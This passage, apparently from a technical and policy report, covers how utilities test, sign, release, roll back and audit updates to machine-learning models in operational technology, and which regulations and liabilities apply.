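If a model fails with probability p in each independent trial, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, the utility needs enough trials that a model with a rate of 0.1% would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 random trials without a failure are enough to support the claim. If one trial fails, the utility needs about 4,740 trials in total.

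The trials have to be independent and typical of the conditions the model will face. Three thousand recorded hours cover 125 days, and errors in neighbouring hours are similar, so the hours count for much less than 3,000 trials. If each day counted as one trial, 3,000 trials would require more than eight years of records. A rate averaged over all days also hides how the model performs on rare days, so the engineers report results for severe cold separately.

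The calculation doesn't apply to inputs that an attacker chooses. Three thousand random trials would almost certainly miss the attack that silenced the pump detector, although that attack works every time.

### Retesting robustness

New weights can make a model vulnerable to attacks that failed before. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) studied replacements among seven image classifiers trained to resist attack. Even when the new classifier was more robust overall, attacks on roughly 2% to 6% of all test images succeeded against it after failing against the old one.

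Fine-tuning could do far more damage to robustness. In one case, Angioni and colleagues applied positive-congruent training to the replacement, which reduced its ordinary error from 12.89% to 6.77% and its negative flips from 3.34% to 1.20%. The update was a clear success by the usual tests, but its error under attack rose from 40.65% to 66.10%. When they included attacks in the fine-tuning, the error under attack was 40.45%, but the ordinary error fell only to 11.25%.

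These figures come from tests on small photographs, and load forecasters may lose more or less robustness. Still, the retest takes little effort compared with the risk. The testers keep the same S, the set of changes an attacker could make, but run a new search against version 4.4, because replaying the worst inputs found for version 4.2 would only show whether the old attacks still work. They also check whether any instrument or data check they assumed when defining S has changed since April.

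### Approval and signing

A second engineer reviews the tests, and operations agrees to the release date, as with a relay setting. The head of load forecasting also signs a short list of the conditions in which version 4.4 is worse than version 4.2. The fuel-purchasing desk gets the list because its spreadsheet uses the forecast.

The utility then puts the weights, scaling file, limits and code into one package and signs it. The signing program computes a hash of the package and combines it with a secret key. The server uses the matching public key to check the signature before it loads the model. An intruder who replaces a file can recalculate an ordinary checksum, but can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. The people who train models shouldn't hold that key, so that nobody can both build and release a model.

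A signature shows who released the package and that nobody has altered it since. It is not evidence of quality, because a poisoned model can have a valid signature. Signatures on old packages also remain valid, so an intruder could install an earlier version with a known weakness. The server therefore needs a list of the versions it may load, currently 4.2 and 4.4.

### Stages before full use

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to test first on equipment built for testing, where simple tests allow quick corrections, then on more realistic systems with hardware in the loop (a real controller running against a simulated process), and last in production.

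| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation on recorded or invented data | Errors in rare conditions; effects of the model's own actions | Late or missing live data; anything the simulator gets wrong |
| Hardware in the loop | Slow responses, wrong units, rounding on the real device | Faults in field sensors; how operators react |
| Running beside the old system without acting | Problems with live data; disagreements with the old version | Effects of acting on the output; conditions that don't occur during the trial |
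| Limited release | Effects on operators and other programs | Effects that appear only at full scale |

The second stage needs a real PLC for a pump controller, but only a copy of the scheduling program on a test server for the forecaster. If version 4.4 labelled each forecast with the start of the hour and the program read that label as the end, the program would plan for every change in demand an hour early. One run of the scheduling program would reveal this error, which no accuracy test would find.

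Version 4.4 then runs beside version 4.2 for 30 days. This stage mainly tests the live connections, because 30 daily forecasts without a failure would only rule out a failure rate above about 10%. In the limited release that comes next, the scheduling program uses version 4.4's forecasts, but any that differ from version 4.2's by more than 3% go to the shift supervisor first.

Utilities could learn more from such trials by pooling them. NERC's *New Technology Enablement and Field Testing* (2024) explains that a utility can run a formal field test only in connection with an approved request to write or revise a standard, so it must identify the gap in the standards before the test begins. The paper proposes regional trials of new technology, including machine learning, without that condition. The proposal is only a concept, but shared results would show how a model performs across more kinds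 of weather and equipment than one utility sees in a month.

### Accepting or reversing the change

The utility sets its limits before the release, when nobody has a reason to excuse a bad result. It accepts version 4.4 if the average error stays below 2.5% for 28 days and no forecast arrives late. It reverses the change if the seven-day average exceeds 3%, or if any forecast misses by more than 8% and nobody can explain why. Because the release is in October, acceptance stays provisional until the model has run through a cold spell. The utility logs which version produced each forecast. CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend logging an AI system's decisions under an identity separate from those of users and other machines, which makes it easier to trace a bad schedule.

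To reverse the change, staff have to restore the whole package, because combining the old weights with the new scaling file would create a third, untested version. They also need to check anything that has adapted to the new version, such as a correction that the scheduling program applies to recent errors. Staff can find out how long the restoration and checks take by rehearsing them.

Version 4.2 still doesn't account for the data centre, so going back to it means accepting a 3% error, which is lower than the simple fallback's 4%. Reversal can't undo decisions that people and programs have already made, such as leaving a slow-starting steam unit off, so operators also have to review the current schedule.

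### Pre-approved change plans

If the utility retrains every quarter, repeating every approval is slow. A pre-approved change plan lets reviewers agree once on the permitted changes and the tests each release must pass. The EU AI Act allows something similar, as the previous section explained, but the most developed scheme covers medical devices in the United States.

Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application, provided the device keeps its intended use. Under the FDA's final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, the plan should describe each change, set out a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, and assess the benefits and risks, including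 how the changes affect each other. An update that fails the agreed tests can't go ahead under the plan.

The FDA authorised an early plan of this kind in February 2020, for software that helps users take ultrasound images of the heart. The guidance recommends that a plan cover only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. There is little public evidence on how devices perform after planned updates, partly because these updates need no new application and manufacturers keep the test results in their own records.

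For the forecaster, a plan could allow quarterly retraining with the same code and inputs. Each release would have to pass the data review, the one-point limit for every condition and the attack test. The plan would not cover adding the data centre's schedule. It would expire after a year, or earlier if S changed. Using the plan would save most of the approval time but would not reduce the testing.

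The medical precedent only partly fits a grid. A manufacturer can often test an update on images from thousands of patients with known diagnoses, while a utility may have recordings of three ice storms. A faulty device harms patients one at a time, so doctors may notice after a few cases, whereas a bad forecast affects the whole grid at once. The FDA also reviews a manufacturer's plan before anyone uses it, but no regulator in North America does this for load forecasters. A utility that adopts the idea would therefore have to find an independent reviewer to avoid approving its own plan.

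### Security patches that can't wait

Suppose researchers find a flaw in the library that runs the forecaster's weights that could let an intruder take over the server. The security team wants to install the patch tonight, but the full set of tests takes six weeks.

The patch changes the library but not the weights, so the utility can use a much shorter test. Engineers run the 10,000 baseline hours through the old and patched libraries and compare the outputs, which takes minutes. If the largest difference is 0.01 MW, the earlier evidence on accuracy still holds for practical purposes. If some forecasts change by 200 MW, the model needs requalification. In the meantime, the utility can cut the server's outside connections or switch to the fallback. The fallback would raise the average error from about 2.1% to 4%, or by 285 MW, which most utilities could probably accept for a few weeks.

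Restoring the complete version 4.2 package would bring back the flaw that the patch fixed. To reverse the model change, the utility has to build and sign a package with the old weights and the patched library.

The conflict is harder to resolve when the new weights are the security update, as with a malware detector that has to recognise a new attack. Six weeks of testing would leave the plant exposed to that attack. The utility can install the new detector immediately, keep the old one running, and raise an alert if either finds something. This keeps all the old detections but produces more false alarms. Until testing is complete, the new detector should only raise alerts, because a detector that blocks files could stop a control program by mistake.

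### Models that learn while in service

A model that adjusts its weights every hour produces 8,760 versions a year. The utility could automate some of the tests, but no engineer could review the results, and after a bad forecast nobody would know how far back to go for a sound version. An intruder who can alter live data could also influence the weights without waiting for a retraining. A learned controller adds another problem because its actions affect the data it learns from.

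The argument for letting a model update itself in service is that a fixed model gets worse between releases. Spoek and colleagues' results show that the loss can be substantial over several years, but they don't show that a utility needs to update its model every hour. For ordinary load forecasting, monthly or quarterly releases with a drift monitor are probably frequent enough. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that owners continuously refine models with new OT data and validate them in simulated environments before deployment. An owner can do both with regular releases, but would struggle to with a model that changes itself in service.

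Newer forecasters complicate change control because they can adapt without changing their weights. Spoek and colleagues tested two general-purpose models that read the last 12 weeks of data each time they make a forecast. On the Munich network in 2024, their errors were 12.48% and 13.07%, against 14.61% for the best model trained on the network's own data. The comparison assumed perfect weather forecasts. Anyone who alters the last 12 weeks of records can alter tomorrow's forecast without changing the weights or their hash. For such a model, the behavioural baseline must therefore include each test case's 12 weeks of input data, and the data review must happen before every forecast, which in practice means automatic checks.

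Adaptation within fixed limits is easier to defend. The utility could let the forecaster add a correction of up to 300 MW in either direction, based on last week's errors. Engineers can test the model with the correction at both limits before release, and an intruder who corrupts the recent data can move the correction by at most 600 MW, from one limit to the other.

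## Which rules apply, and who is answerable

Few binding rules mention machine learning components in OT. None in force in North America appears to require a utility to show that its load forecaster or leak detector can withstand altered inputs. The EU's AI Act will impose a similar requirement from December 2027, but only for a limited group of models. Most of the detailed advice is in voluntary guidance.

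| Document | Do owners have to follow it? | Robustness to altered inputs | Records | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP standards | Yes, on the North American bulk power system | No test of a model's output | Evidence of compliance, normally for three years | The utility |
| New York's order on AI | Yes, for utilities in the state | Nothing | A report on AI use twice a year | The utility |
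| EU AI Act | From 2 December 2027, for safety components | Measures against adversarial examples and poisoning, where appropriate | Technical documents for ten years, logs for at least six months | Mainly the provider; the owner for how it uses the system |
| IEC 62443 | Only if a contract or law says so | Protection of files and networks, not of a model's accuracy | Logs of unauthorised changes | Separate duties for owners, system builders and suppliers |
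| Joint guidance of December 2025 | No | Threat models that include adversarial inputs and poisoning | Inputs and outputs, with times | The owner, in roles agreed with vendors |

### North America

The CIP standards bind the utilities and grid operators that NERC registers, but not their vendors. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (January 2026) reviews whether the standards still protect the grid well enough as threats change. NERC staff and regional experts scored 22 risks for likelihood, impact and the strength of existing protections, then took account of an industry survey. Attacks on AI tools ranked 21st, ahead only of regulatory lag. NERC's example of such an attack is a poisoned dataset that makes an automatic voltage system move transformer taps back and forth until the grid becomes unstable and customers lose power.

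AI's low rank comes mostly from its likelihood score of 2.25 out of 5. Its impact score of 3.33 was higher than those for vehicle chargers and stolen grid data, which both ranked above it. Likelihood depends partly on past incidents and known attack techniques, so an attack nobody has publicly confirmed will score low on likelihood however much harm it could do. The survey adds little certainty, because *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) reports 88 responses, of which 43 showed fatigue with the number of risks.

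NERC also matched each risk with the controls that would reduce it. For AI, it listed only better playbooks for responding to incidents, and left out configuration and change management, which it matched with 14 other risks. This omission is hard to defend, because a poisoned dataset does its damage when a model is retrained on it, and change management is the process for deciding whether the retrained model goes into service. The list also covers only attacks on AI, so it leaves out drift and mistakes in retraining.

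Neither the roadmap's recommendations nor the actions in Buchanan's July 2026 status report are specific to AI. The most relevant of them is a project on third-party cloud services, because vendors may run their models there. NERC has raised that project to high priority. The American Public Power Association describes a NERC white paper on AI in real-time grid operations, but white papers create no duties.

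State regulators have started by collecting information. According to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations by August 2026, and only Arizona's had opened a formal examination. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that in September, New York's commission ordered utilities to report twice a year on which types of AI they use and how, with the first reports due within 60 days. The commission will use the reports to decide what regulation is needed.

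FERC has been clearer about responsibility, though only for energy trading. On 19 November 2026 its enforcement office published advice on complying with an existing rule for companies that trade with the help of AI. Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026) explains that relying on AI is no defence against a charge of market manipulation, even if the software directed the trades. FERC also recommends that companies routinely test AI-generated strategies on past data and audit them.

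### The EU AI Act

Of these laws, only the AI Act mentions adversarial examples. Its strictest duties cover high-risk systems, including safety components of infrastructure. The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, describe these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but aren't needed to run the service. One of their examples is water pressure monitoring. The recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity, so many intrusion detectors are probably outside the category.

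Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the system must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The Act sets no numerical limit and doesn't define S, the set of changes the system has to withstand. European standards bodies are working on these details. Until they finish, a provider could test against an unrealistically small S and still argue that it complies.

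Providers of infrastructure systems also assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to check the result before sale, so their records matter a great deal if something goes wrong. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. Providers and owners must each keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Owners must also follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. An owner with reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure must normally be reported within two days.

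These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus entered into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems in service before the new date generally come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly, so a water company that installs a pressure model in early 2027 could run it for years without having to meet Article 15. It isn't clear how much retraining would count as a significant design change.

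### Voluntary guidance

The joint guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published on 3 December 2025 is the nearest thing to a common international policy on AI in OT. Their co-authors are the NSA and the FBI in the United States, and the cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance has four principles:

- Understand AI, including its particular risks in OT.
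- Consider whether AI is the right tool for the specific use, compared with established technology.
- Establish governance, testing and clear accountability.
- Build oversight and fail-safe measures into the systems.

The agencies want chief executives and security chiefs to commit to this work, and owners to agree on roles with the manufacturer, the OT supplier and any integrator. They state that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", but leave each owner to decide who is responsible. They set no minimum level of robustness.

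They also admit that current international AI standards are broadly written for IT. They list three documents on securing AI from ETSI, a European standards body, and tell owners to evaluate how far such standards apply to OT. Owners who ask a vendor for a certificate should therefore check whether the standard behind it covers slow controllers, falsified sensor readings or a process that can't stop for an update.

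NIST plans to fill part of this gap. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a version of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for critical infrastructure, including OT. ANSI (2026) lists examples such as optimisation systems that degrade gracefully in bad conditions while alerting a human supervisor. The April document is only a concept note, and NIST has invited owners and standards bodies to help shape the profile.

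NIST is also revising its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), and the draft is open for comment until 30 November 2026. The announcement's list of updates includes more advice on asset management and network monitoring but doesn't mention AI.

NIST's plans for incident response may be more useful after a failure. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part for cyber security incidents involving AI and another for misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. This split would suit operational technology, where a model can cause harm without an attacker. NIST will also examine what logs should record about a model's origin and life cycle, and what forensic evidence they should preserve.

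Anyone looking for these documents now has to search for both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs US agencies to replace the first term with the second in official communications. The new term covers the same technologies, so a federal document about super intelligence may apply to an ordinary load forecaster. NIST (2026) already uses "SI" on one of its pages.

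EPRI's SAFERai.power initiative is aimed at utilities. T&D World reports that EPRI will produce a framework of AI risks and failure modes, templates for documenting a system's risks, and an open-source assessment toolkit. So far, only the announcement appears to be public. The templates could be the most useful part, because vendors and utilities would both fill them in, and differences between their accounts would be easy to see. The founding members include NERC and many large utilities, as well as Microsoft and NVIDIA, which sell AI products and benefit if utilities adopt them quickly.

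### Are existing security practices enough?

Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, thinks owners already have most of what they need. He says in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that those who follow the IEC 62443 standards "should have little risk from embedded AI". Under the standards, owners divide a plant into zones and allow traffic between them only through defined routes called conduits. If no conduit connects a controller to the internet, a model inside it can't send data out, and a vendor can't update it remotely without anyone noticing. Two Rockwell Automation employees quoted in the article agree that AI doesn't fundamentally change how owners should manage security.

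The best argument for this view is that many owners still lack the basics. NERC found that the strongest protections against nearly every major cyber risk to the grid are basic measures applied consistently, such as accurate asset lists, configuration management and patching. A utility with an exposed remote connection would probably reduce its risk more by closing it than by paying for an attack test on its forecaster. Zones also help against adversarial inputs, because each channel an intruder can't reach makes S smaller. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk for the regional reliability body Texas RE, Dziho (2026) likewise advises utilities to fit AI into their existing NERC and CIP frameworks, along with human review and data quality checks.

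Food Engineering also cites an IBM study in which 97% of organisations with AI-related breaches lacked proper access controls for AI. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the article doesn't say how many organisations without a breach lacked the same controls, and the breaches happened in business systems.

The main weakness in Reynolds's position is that a conduit can carry a permitted reading that is false. The intruder on the water tank's radio link sends false levels over a route that has to stay open because the leak detector needs the data. Zones also don't prevent drift, or stop an authorised engineer from installing a retrained forecaster that then fails in severe cold. Reynolds is right about models that communicate where they shouldn't, but his argument doesn't show that a model's output is reliable.

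Eric Swidey argues that utilities need evidence specific to their models. He imagines a utility that monitors its internal network to comply with CIP-015-1. The monitoring system flags 10,000 events a day, and an AI tool passes only 500 of them to analysts. By the time an auditor asks why the tool dismissed one of the other 9,500, the utility may have retrained it three times and kept no record of the version that made the decision. Swidey wants a tamper-proof record made at the time of each decision, and a separate system that challenges the decision before it becomes final.

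The experiments on model updates support his conclusion better than his audit example does. In Angioni and colleagues' tests, an update that made a model more accurate also made it much easier to attack, and ordinary security checks wouldn't reveal the added vulnerability.

Swidey overstates what CIP-015-1 requires, though. Utilities must have methods to detect and evaluate unusual network activity, and they must keep data on activity they judge anomalous. The rule doesn't require a written reason for each of 9,500 dismissals, and human analysts working through a long list rarely write one. Swidey gives no example of a regulator penalising a utility for an unexplained AI decision. His second system could also miss the same things as the first, and if it learned from data, the utility would have another model to test.

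Both sides have commercial interests. ISA develops the standards that Reynolds recommends and offers training in them, while Rockwell sells control equipment and security services. Swidey's company, Thirty Seven, offers AI decision-making frameworks to regulated businesses.

On the evidence, owners should begin with zones, access control and change detection, because testing a model achieves little if an intruder can replace it the next day. A model whose wrong output could damage equipment, hide an attack or leave the grid short of power also needs the accuracy and attack tests that existing security practice leaves out. A model that sorts photographs of utility poles for human inspectors could probably do without the attack tests.

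### Who answers for a bad update

Suppose a vendor sells a utility a model that estimates how much current a power line can safely carry. Wind cools the line, so the model often allows 1,100 amperes when the fixed limit is 900. The vendor retrains the model and releases version 5.1, promising better accuracy. The utility confirms that the average error has fallen and installs the new version.

On a hot evening with almost no wind, version 5.1 still gives 1,100 amperes as a safe current. The operator leaves 1,080 amperes on the line. The line heats up, sags into a tree and trips. Neighbouring lines then overload, and 40,000 customers lose power.

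In the United States, NERC and FERC would hold the utility responsible for any violation of the reliability standards, since the vendor isn't registered with NERC. According to Mondaq, it is an open question whether a violation caused by an AI-driven decision carries the same exposure as one caused by a person, though FERC's position on trading suggests that it does. Under NERC's guidelines, the penalty depends partly on whether the utility had a compliance programme, reported the violation itself and cooperated with the investigation. Good records could therefore reduce the penalty but wouldn't excuse the violation.

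The vendor answers mainly to the utility, under their contract. If the vendor's own tests showed that version 5.1 was worse in light wind and the release note omitted this, the utility may have a strong claim, especially if the contract required disclosure. If the vendor disclosed the weakness and the utility installed the update anyway, much more of the fault lies with the utility.

In the EU, the answer would also depend on whether the model was a safety component and whether the AI Act's new duties applied to it. If so, the vendor would answer to public authorities for its testing and documentation, and the utility for how it monitored and used the model. Either could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The utility could also take on the vendor's duties if it had substantially modified the model.

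Whether it is fair to blame the operator depends on what the operator knew. If the screen showed the 900-ampere limit and a wind speed near zero, and the operator had learned to distrust the model in such weather, the operator made a mistake by leaving 1,080 amperes on the line. If the screen showed only the model's advice and the written procedure was to follow it, the managers who approved that procedure had effectively made the decision in advance.

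An investigator can settle most of these questions only if all three have kept the right records.

| Who | What they should keep | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Sources and range of the training data; test results for the old and new versions in each wind condition; the release note; a copy of every version | Whether the vendor knew about the weakness |
| Utility engineers | Acceptance tests; names of the people who approved the update; file hashes; the time version 5.1 went into service | Whether anyone tested it in light wind |
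| Control room | The model's inputs and outputs, with times; what the screen showed; the operator's actions, training and written procedure | Whether the operator could have noticed the error |

For a high-risk system, the AI Act would require the vendor to keep much of its share of the records. In the United States, the utility can't rely on any law to require this, so its contract should oblige the vendor to keep these records and hand them over after an incident. The contract should also specify who gets the archived versions if the vendor closes.

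The legal retention periods may be too short for an investigation. If the utility deleted its logs after six months, the minimum under the AI Act, it couldn't reconstruct a bad decision found in the next annual review. It would be more sensible to keep the model's inputs and outputs for three years, as utilities normally do with CIP evidence.

### What an auditor can ask

A neural network can't produce the kind of explanation for an alarm that an engineer would give. Some tools estimate which inputs most influenced the output, but CISA and ASD's ACSC consider it an open question whether these techniques are adequate for operational technology. Auditors can get better evidence by testing the model than by requesting an explanation of its output.

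The simplest test is to reproduce the decision. The utility loads the version that was running at the time, feeds it the stored inputs and checks that it raises the same alarm. This requires an archived copy of the model and a record of each event's inputs, output, time and model hash. If each record takes two kilobytes, 10,000 events a day add up to about seven gigabytes a year, which costs almost nothing to store. The full computational trace that Swidey asks for instead would be a list of a million multiplications, no easier to understand than the weights. A language model may give a different answer when rerun, so the utility has to rely on its record of the original.

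An auditor can also ask what would have changed the result. Suppose a pump alarm disappears when engineers replace one vibration reading with its usual value, but not when they do the same with any other reading. That reading was decisive for the alarm, but someone still has to inspect the pump to find out whether the alarm was correct.

Checking dismissed events takes more work because there are so many. In Swidey's example, analysts could review a random 100 of the 9,500 dismissed events each day. If none of the 3,000 events checked over 30 days was a real problem, the utility could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of dismissed events are real problems. That could still be nine a day, and any of them might be an intrusion. The utility should therefore also insert simulated intrusions and record how many the tool passes to analysts.

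An auditor's authority to demand evidence or tests depends on the rule. If a utility uses an AI tool to evaluate network events under CIP-015-1, a CIP auditor can reasonably ask how the tool does this and what evidence shows that it works. But the CIP standards give the auditor no clear basis for demanding that the utility test a load forecaster's accuracy or resistance to attack. For now, the utility's management, its board or a state regulator would have to ask for such tests.
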